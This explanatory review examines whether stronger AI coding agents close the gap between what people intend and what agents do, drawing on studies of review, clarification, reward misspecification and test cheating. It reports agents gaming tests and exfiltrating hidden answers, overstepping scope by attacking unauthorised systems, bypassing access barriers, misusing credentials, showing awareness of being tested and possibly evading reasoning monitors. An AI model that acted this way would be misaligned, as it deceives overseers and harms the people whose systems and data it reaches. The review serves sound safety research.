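Signal detection theory, a standard way to model such decisions, shows how this could work in code review. Suppose each change gives the reviewer a feeling of suspicion that varies at random in a bell curve. The average is 0 for correct changes and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The reviewer stops a change if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. If e is the share of changes that are wrong and missing an error is ten times as costly as stopping a good change, the threshold with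 the lowest expected cost is

1 + ½ × ln((1 − e) / (10e))

When e falls, the threshold rises, because a suspicious change is more likely to be a false alarm.

| Share of changes that are wrong | Share of errors missed | Escaped errors per 1,000 changes | Correct changes stopped per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 15 | 155 |
| 2% | 42% | 8 | 36 |
| 0.5% | 69% | 3 | 6 |

This reviewer is no less skilled in the last row than in the first. Missing 69% of the errors is sensible when nearly everything is correct and false alarms do harm. Escaped errors per change still fall from row to row, so rarer errors alone do not make the better generator more dangerous. But when the error share falls from 10% to 2%, a rise of about 75% in the number of changes would return the total number of escaped errors to its earlier level.

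Real reviewers may do worse than this one if they get bored, or relax because the last 200 changes were fine. They may do better if they know which changes to suspect. The company could keep them alert by planting a few known faults among the changes they review, as airports do by showing baggage screeners fake images of weapons.

It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to AI-written code, because none of the three company and developer studies tested it directly by planting errors at different rates. In Chen and Stratton's earlier data, reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests, so errors were not yet rare. Approvals without comment rose at He's company. Reviewers there may have expected few problems, but a doubled workload would also explain the rise.

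### Approval without understanding

The *responsibility vacuum* argument, put forward in January 2026, is that people can keep approving changes after they have stopped understanding them. A company may still require a named engineer to approve every change and have a record of each approval, but the approval adds no check if the engineer has not understood the change. It may also be unfair to hold engineers responsible for faults they were not given time to find.

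Some evidence suggests that human reviewers are not keeping pace. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment both before and after the increase in volume, so the number of silent approvals roughly tripled. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review, and that contributors who did not own the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites another study in which people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

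A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have understood it. An experienced engineer can understand a spelling fix in seconds and has no reason to comment on it. Someone who spent an hour guiding an agent may also know the resulting code well, though they are not an independent reviewer. The extra comments and longer reviews in Chen and Stratton's data suggest that many people still engage with the code before approving it.

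Pressure to approve code faster is likely to grow, because slow review limits output. In Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. A company could pursue the larger gain with smaller changes and better tests, which would help reviewers understand code sooner. It could also raise the limit for automatic approval. Woodruff points out that either choice would reduce the time to approval on a manager's dashboard. To find out whether reviewers still understand the code, the manager could ask a few of them what a change they approved last week does when a payment request times out.

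## Whether stronger generators understand what was meant

An engineer can understand every line of a change and still approve something nobody wanted, if the instruction left out what mattered. The generator may fail to infer what people wanted, or it may infer it correctly and still do something else, for example because a test rewards a shortcut. A generator that understands intent better helps only in the first case.

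Optimists expect stronger generators to know more about what people mean, because understanding people is itself a capability. In the case of the agent that silently dropped duplicate refund requests, a weak model may know only that duplicates are often a mistake. A stronger one may also know that customers sometimes buy two identical shirts and expect a refund for each, so it fills in more of the same vague instruction correctly. Pessimists reply that people give stronger generators longer tasks, which leave more unsaid.

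### Knowing what people value

An older debate concerns a more ambitious version of the optimistic claim. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for warning about AI, had long argued that human values are too complex to specify easily for a machine. Barnett (2023) replied in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 could already tell people which outcomes were good or bad nearly as well as an ordinary person.

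Barnett's claim covered what an AI discloses as well as what it understands. He points out that an AI could understand human values but lie about them or stay silent, which would make it useless as a guide. GPT-4, however, gave its judgements openly when asked. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use a successor's answers as an adequate measure of how good an outcome is.

MIRI researchers answered that they expected a very capable AI to understand human values without being motivated by them, and had never expected it to misunderstand people. Barnett accepted that distinction, so part of the dispute was about what MIRI had claimed. But the two sides also disagreed about how good an AI's judgement of human values has to be. A small error in a powerful system's picture of those values could lead to very different outcomes, so matching an ordinary person's judgement may not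 be enough. The two sides also seemed to mean different things by "human values", which could be the answers people give when asked or what they would want after far more thought.

An ordinary person's judgment is a useful standard for everyday work. A payments company would benefit from an agent that judged refund rules as well as a sensible employee does. But judging an outcome that somebody describes is easier than noticing, in the middle of a job, that a choice needs judging. If someone had asked, GPT-4 would probably have answered that the customer should get money for both shirts.

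### How unstated choices add up

Suppose a task leaves n choices unstated, and the generator guesses each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the result matches the user's wishes throughout is

p^n

A small fix to the refund code might involve 10 such choices, and a whole new refund system 200.

| Guesses that are right | Tasks with 10 choices that match throughout | Tasks with 200 choices that match throughout |
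|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 90% |

The large task has 20 times as many choices as the small one, so to do as well on it, the generator has to cut its wrong guesses from 1% to 0.05%. By this measure, the intent gap narrows only if the rate of wrong guesses falls by a larger factor than the number of choices grows.

The measure is strict. At 99% accuracy per guess, the large task contains two wrong guesses on average, the same as 20 small tasks with 200 choices in total. Splitting up the work gives people a chance to correct one mistake before the agent builds on it. Many wrong guesses are also harmless, such as a button in the wrong shade of blue. And guesses are not really independent. An agent that thinks the company's customers are businesses, when they are shoppers, may get 30 choices wrong at once, while an agent that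 knows they are shoppers gets nearly all of them right.

Asking questions can help a great deal if the agent knows which choices it is unsure about. Suppose its guess is wrong 9% of the time on each of 20 difficult choices, and 0.1% of the time on each of the other 180. The average error rate is still about 1%, and the chance of a complete match is still about 13%. If the agent asks about the 20 difficult choices and gets correct answers, that chance rises to 84%. If the error rate were 1% on all 200 choices, asking about 20 of them would raise it only to 16%.

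### Whether models notice what is missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested in *Ambig-SWE* whether coding agents can tell when they need to ask questions. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that people had screened for clear descriptions, and had GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a vague summary. Each agent received either the original issue or the summary, and could question another model that played the user and had the full description. An ideal agent would always ask questions when given a summary and never when given an original issue.

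| Model | Vague issues where it failed to ask, neutral prompt | Complete issues where it asked anyway, neutral prompt | Vague issues where it failed to ask, strong prompt | Complete issues where it asked anyway, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

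The neutral prompt told agents they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt told them that asking was critical to success. Under the neutral prompt, the share of necessary questions that agents failed to ask fell by almost half from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4. Under the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 missed more of these questions than Sonnet 3.5, but it almost never asked when it didn't need to, so it was better at telling vague issues from complete ones.

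Qwen 3 Coder solves about as many SWE-bench issues as Sonnet 4, yet it never asked a question under any prompt. Being good at coding therefore does not automatically make a model good at asking questions, and the researchers suspect that training that rewards only finished tasks is partly responsible. The test may slightly underrate models that ask later, because it counted only questions in the first three turns. The two Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask only about what they could not find there.

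In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. Sonnet 3.5 then did about 80% as well on vague issues as on complete ones, and Sonnet 4 about 89% as well. Sonnet 4 also had up to 100 turns per issue instead of 30, which may have helped. Haiku 3.5 is a weaker programmer than Sonnet 3.5, but it reached about the same share of its own performance on complete issues.

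Later models vary just as widely. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of longer tasks with details removed, agents know they can ask questions but do not have to. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which draws on those tasks, reports 100 sessions per model on vague office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Sonnet 4 was tested on different tasks, so these results do not show whether Sonnet 4.5 asks less than it did. When the models did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when a wrong guess may already have shaped much of it.

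### What missing instructions cost

Two experiments from October 2026 measured how much worse newer models perform when instructions are vague. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, and then writes the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

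GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The 6% and 5% scores probably overstate how much vague requests hurt performance. The tests require particular input and output formats, so a program could do what the client wanted and still fail because it stored dates differently. The gap between 49% and 75% is more informative. The client would have answered any relevant question, so much of that gap probably comes from questions the agent did not ask and answers it did not fully understand.

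The researchers also measured understanding directly. After each conversation with the client, a separate copy of the agent answered questions about the requirements, so the copy that wrote the software got no hints from them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.1% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. Astra also passed more of the tasks, 67% against 57%, though with only 100 tasks that difference could be chance. The improvement in understanding is fairly good evidence for the optimists, but the agents were told to ask about critical details, and many users give no such instruction.

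Even in these results, the risk of failure from each choice adds up. Each task had about five tested requirements, so if failures were independent, a 67% pass rate would mean that Astra met each requirement about 92% of the time. At that rate, it would pass only about 4% of jobs with 40 requirements. For 6% to 8% of requirements, depending on the model, the agent correctly explained what the client wanted but then wrote code that failed the requirement's test, so misunderstanding doesn't account for all the failures.

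In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from 48 computer tasks. They ran five models in four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees), for 20,160 runs in total. An agent succeeded if it finished the task and followed the rules, including any it had not seen. Agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the agent's average result under complete instructions.

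| What the instructions left out | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Inputs and other context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A user will notice when an agent lacks a goal, because it usually fails to finish, but an agent that doesn't know a rule finishes as often as ever. In this benchmark, such an agent broke the rule every time it finished. It also rarely asked questions, presumably because nothing in the task looked incomplete. A careful person might have guessed some of the rules, such as leaving a file of credentials alone, but it is unclear how many. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in managing computer infrastructure, where vague instructions mostly led agents to guess rather than fail.

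GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest with vague ones. They averaged 17.0% and 13.6% across the vague versions, compared with 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The five models ranked in the same order in the estimates with answers, which suggests that the GPT models' low ranking wasn't due to sensibly stopping to ask. Agents asked in 26.6% of vague runs in one harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Changing the harness might therefore do more than buying a stronger model for a company that wants its agents to ask more often.

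### Code that passes tests but not maintainers

Open-source projects have many requirements that nobody writes into an issue, such as how to name things and where new code belongs. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives an idea of how much these requirements matter. For the study, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

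Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their pass rates on the automated tests.

Only part of this shortfall belongs to the intent gap. The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, which are ordinary errors that the tests missed. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, which an issue usually doesn't include. METR suspects that better prompting could solve many of these problems. If so, the models often lacked information or direction more than skill.

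The study covered five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but does not clearly show whether the shortfall changed between them. Acceptance by maintainers improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the shortfall may have widened. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance improved faster than test scores.

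The change in the reasons for rejection favours the optimists. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so the newer model seems to have learned more of maintainers' unstated expectations. However, GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models, although it passed about as many tests. The newest of these models dates from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

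### Why nobody can certify that the gap is closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that however capable agents become, people generally cannot certify that they have closed the requirement gap between their wishes and the written requirements. Certification would require showing that the requirements allow exactly the behaviour people would accept in every possible situation. One way to do that would be to record people's verdicts on every situation in advance, but this would require a complete description of everything in the world that could matter. People also revise their views when they see results, and they can often judge a concrete case without being able to state the rule they are applying.

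Another way would be to build a model that predicts people's verdicts. But two such models can agree on every past case and disagree about the next one. Suppose the payments company has approved every refund so far, all of them below $100. "Approve every refund" and "approve every refund below $1,000" both fit that record, but they lead to different verdicts on the first request for $1,500.

The model gap, between the conditions that developers assume and the real ones, is hard to certify as closed for a related reason. Developers cannot find out what their assumptions omit by reasoning from those same assumptions. Adding detail gives them a larger set of assumptions, which may also omit something. They could instead test the software in the real world, but some conditions, such as a large outage, are too expensive or dangerous to create, and others don't exist yet.

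The argument has exceptions when both what people want and the situations that can arise are limited and fixed. If people want only the correct sum from an 8-bit adder, wrapping around at 256, engineers can specify that exactly and check all 65,536 pairs of inputs. They can then certify that the intent and verification gaps are closed for that property, though not for heat or power consumption.

This argument is about certainty and doesn't show that the gaps are large. People rely every day on colleagues whose understanding nobody has certified. Krentsel and colleagues also expect stronger agents to deal with common omissions and leave the rare ones and those peculiar to one organisation, so each further omission may take more work to find. For example, an agent might learn how deletion normally works but not whether a deleted file should stay deleted after somebody restores a backup. This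 is plausible, but overall harm could still fall even if each remaining omission takes more work to find, and the paper leaves the measurement to future research.

### When the mistake is about the world

An agent can fully understand what someone wants and still act against it because it is wrong about the facts. Krentsel and colleagues discuss a case from Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In three runs, Claude models doing cybersecurity exercises reached the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

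A model could know that the organisers wanted it to attack only the practice machines and still attack a real one that it mistook for a practice machine. Stating the wish more clearly would not have corrected that mistake, but checking that the exercise had no connection to the internet would have. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment.

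The case is only partly about facts, and Krentsel and colleagues assign it to both gaps. The models continued despite evidence that the systems were real, and their instructions did not require them to stop if the environment contradicted its description. Most people would consider that requirement obvious once somebody mentioned it. A stronger model might both notice the contradiction and guess that it should stop and report it. The rate of three runs in 141,006, or about one in 47,000, is a poor estimate of how often a model would make this mistake given the opportunity, because many of the runs may have had no route to the internet.

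### When people have not decided

Sometimes a generator can't infer what a user wants because the user hasn't formed a preference yet. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a company that realises only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that it wants a person to approve large ones. Before that, the company had no wish about large refunds for even a perfect generator to infer. The generator could at most have predicted what the company would decide later.

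The clarification experiments mostly leave this problem out, because their simulated users work from a fixed description of what they want. In the real Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar where clients added requirements after their first request, an average of 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation and 31% came later. Some clients may have forgotten to mention the later requirements, and others may have discovered what they wanted only when they saw the work. When a client's requirements changed, Li and colleagues used the final version, which a freelancer could not have known when the job started.

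People within a company may also disagree. Suppose three departments rank three ways of handling a duplicate refund request.

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Pay at once | Wait a day | Ask a manager |
| Finance | Wait a day | Ask a manager | Pay at once |
| Legal | Ask a manager | Pay at once | Wait a day |

Two of the three departments prefer paying at once to waiting, two prefer waiting to asking a manager, and two prefer asking a manager to paying at once. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Even an agent that knew all three rankings exactly could not work out what the majority wants, and if it picked an option and carried on, it would be making the company's decision itself.

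A capable agent can still help by finding such conflicts early and bringing them to somebody with the authority to settle them. Sion and April propose that agents draft a list of what the software must demonstrate before release and record ambiguities as open questions for a person to answer, such as whether an administrator may read every user's documents. In their experiment, a verifying agent that had not seen the builder's work found ambiguities in the specifications. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that when nobody is available to answer, the agent take only actions that people can undo. The refund agent could then hold a suspected duplicate until somebody looks at it, and the customer with two shirts would still get the second payment, though late.

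## Whether stronger generators exploit a flawed specification

A generator can correctly identify what people want and still do something else if that scores better. Developers train and select agents by scores, such as the share of tests passed or a rating from another model. Each score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and describes two overlapping kinds. In one, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. In the other, the rule is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the task.

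Pessimists argue that stronger generators exploit a flawed specification more. A stronger generator finds more ways to raise its score, including some that don't give people what they wanted. A flaw that a weak generator never discovered may then start to do harm, even though nobody has changed the scoring method. The argument holds only if stronger generators both find such shortcuts and take them, and much of the evidence against it concerns whether they take them.

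### A scored feature and an unscored one

Suppose the payments company gives an agent 100 hours of computing time a week to handle refunds. The agent can spend the hours on speed or on accuracy, and both have diminishing returns, so s hours bring a benefit of √s. The company values the two equally but scores only speed, because speed is easier to measure. Then

score = √s

value to the company = √s + √(100 − s)

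| Hours on speed | Hours on accuracy | Score | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 36 | 64 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 96 | 4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the company starts in the top row, a weak agent that shifts 32 hours to speed makes the company better off, but a stronger agent that shifts all 96 leaves it worse off than it was at the start. The score rises with each row, so a manager who watches only the score will see steady improvement.

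The value stops falling at 10 because accuracy cannot drop below zero here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the loss can be much larger. In their model, an agent optimises a score that omits some of the features a person values, and all of these features compete for the same resources. If the agent settles on a final state, the omitted features end up at their lowest possible levels. The agent also eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough and that an endless gain in one feature can't make up for an endless loss in another.

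These assumptions don't always hold. If accurate refunds save time by preventing repeat requests, speed and accuracy partly support each other. The theorem also describes an agent that optimises without limit, and one that stops early may do only good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by using a score that depends on the whole state of the world, including things the agent should leave alone, or by revising the score as they see results. For example, the company could start scoring accuracy when complaints increase. The argument is therefore strongest when the score stays fixed and nobody monitors what it omits.

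### Early experiments on capability and proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the argument with nine flawed scores in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on the flawed scores and measured how well those agents served the true goal. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network. In five of the nine cases, the true result got worse as the network grew, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

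In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten the average journey time, but the score measured average speed. Small networks let a self-driving car merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this behavior.

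The kind of flaw seems to matter. When the score covered the right things but weighted them wrongly, the true result got worse in one case out of four. When it measured something different, or only part of the system, the result got worse in four cases out of five. Capability sometimes helped. In the Atari game, larger agents trained on a score that rewarded staying alive and shooting little flew better and earned more points, the true goal. These were small networks trained from scratch, and the researchers had built in the flaws, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often real specifications cause trouble.

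Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models. Developers often train these against a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers let one large reward model play the part of the people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. In the simplest method, called *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the imitation picks its favourite. The true score, from the large reward model, followed the curve

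true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the imitation, and d measures how far the chosen answers are from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at about 148 answers, and the gain disappears only at about 24 million. The researchers chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then successfully predicted results up to 60,000.

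Simple random noise in the imitation's ratings would not produce this fall. Suppose each rating is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer rated one point higher is then half a point better on average, so choosing higher-rated answers would still improve quality. The fall therefore suggests that the noise doesn't follow this simple pattern or that the ratings have a systematic fault.

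Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but it didn't exploit the imitation more. Its true score peaked at almost the same d, and the difference between its imitation and true scores was almost the same. Larger reward models led to better true scores. This is evidence against the pessimists' argument, though it comes from only two sizes of an old model. The traffic results may differ because Pan and colleagues' larger networks could learn strategies that the smaller ones could not.

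Later work extended the result but did not settle the question about capability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With these methods, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not produce an explicit law for its effect.

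### Coding agents that cheat on tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether coding models would disobey a written instruction in order to pass a test. The researchers altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification. A program that follows the specification cannot pass the altered tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

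GPT-5 cheated on 54% of 349 tasks based on real software projects in which the tests contradicted each other, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. When the researchers changed a single test instead, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks but on only 2.9% of simpler, single-file problems. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or created a value that would register as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

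More capable models generally cheated more on the project tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The measure counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails is recorded as not cheating. Some of the increase with capability could therefore come from greater skill at cheating rather than greater willingness to cheat.

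Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating on the single-file problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the project tasks, a stricter prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%, but letting it hand the task to a person reduced the rate to 9%. This option also reduced o3's rate to 12%, but it worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

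*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and more realistic flaws. Its 30 programming tasks range from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them, although the written specification required the features to work both individually and together. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. One of the worst programs was a "compiler" consisting of a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

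The difference between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking. However, an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together but fails produces the same difference. Much of the improvement in stronger models may therefore come from greater skill rather than less reward hacking.

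Longer tasks worked against this improvement. At the 90th percentile, the difference grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest difference was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the trend matters if people give stronger agents larger jobs. Letting agents keep revising their programs did not reliably help, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

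### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

In June 2026 the problem affected the measurement of capability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it planted code in early submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

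| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate Sol, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had kept trying, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. Based on other benchmark results, METR believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Plotting cheating against capability is therefore difficult, because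 the capability estimate itself depends on how researchers treat the cheating.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least sometimes, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of them. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the authorised scope or explicitly forbidden. Vague instructions may have contributed to some of these cases. OpenAI acknowledges that in one set of AISI runs, Sol took two unauthorised actions after testers gave it internet access without explaining how it could use that access.

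### Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model than Sol, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests in which Astra stayed within its scope better than Sol. In one, agents had to break into a test system, and OpenAI had planted an easier way to the answer in a neighbouring system that the agents had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol attacked the neighbouring system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, agents met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

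AISI's simulations of cybersecurity exercises were less reassuring. Internet access appeared to be available by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects to try to reach its target through them. Other models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. The system card gives no result for Sol in these simulations, so they don't show whether the problem grew or shrank between the two models. Astra also overstepped in one of OpenAI's simulations of ordinary coding work. Asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it without permission to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

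A *scaling law* describes how a result changes with capability across many models under comparable conditions. Two models can't establish one, because many curves pass through any two points. Here even the direction of the change depends on the behaviour, since OpenAI's monitor flagged deception less often in Astra than in Sol but flagged searches for passwords and other credentials more often. Training also changed between the models, as OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training after a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

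Any count of completed attacks also combines willingness with skill:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose two models both attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but the weaker one succeeds in 15% of its attempts and the stronger one in 75%. The weaker model then completes an attack in 6% of runs and the stronger one in 30%, although the stronger model is no more likely to attempt one.

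### What training and instructions can do

OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training. It says it did not build training tasks to resemble the test with the neighbouring system, so Astra's result on that test is some evidence that the effect of this training carries over to new situations. OpenAI also tested the models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran each model with and without a policy on when the agent should get the user's approval, and measured how often problems occurred, such as unauthorised payments or leaks of private data.

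| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra very little, perhaps because Astra already did most of what the policy asked. The reverse happened in AISI's simulated exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A company that uses such an agent could prevent many violations by writing down the limits it considers obvious, although the remaining violations show that a clear rule isn't always enough.

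Misunderstanding does not fully explain Astra's behaviour in these exercises. AISI examined a subset of runs likely to produce violations and found that Astra considered scope in all of them. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when it had recognised them as automated. Astra also often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones.

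Evidence of improvement has the same weakness. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. Serious flags, for actions such as deleting data without asking, fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The improvement remained when tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

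Astra may also be better at avoiding detection. The monitoring model relied on the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. But worse detection would explain the whole drop from 73 flags to 34 only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That would be a large difference, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. After testing Sol, METR had warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to hide them.

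### Whether long tasks produce exploitation or confusion

The pessimists' argument assumes that a strong agent pursues its score consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail in this way or fail erratically. They divided errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

average squared error = bias² + variance

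incoherence = variance / average squared error

Suppose the correct refund is $100. One agent always pays $110, and another pays $90 or $110 at random. Both have an average squared error of 100, but incoherence is 0% for the first and 100% for the second. Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments.

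This means that steady pursuit of the wrong goal explains a smaller share of what goes wrong on long tasks. It does not show that exploitation becomes rarer, because incoherence measures only the proportion of error that comes from variance. If a longer task raises squared bias from 10 to 15 and variance from 10 to 45, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, but systematic error also grows by half.

Selection can also turn random behaviour into exploitation. Suppose the payments company uses best-of-n, running 100 erratic agents and keeping the result with the best test score. If one agent happens to find a fault in the tests, its program may be selected even though none of the agents was trying to exploit anything. A company that selects this way needs a second check that is not used in the selection, such as hidden tests.

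### Separating capability from training

Capability can't be the only cause of cheating, since changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the same problems from 92% to 1%. Later Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that training, too, can outweigh capability, although the models differ in many other ways.

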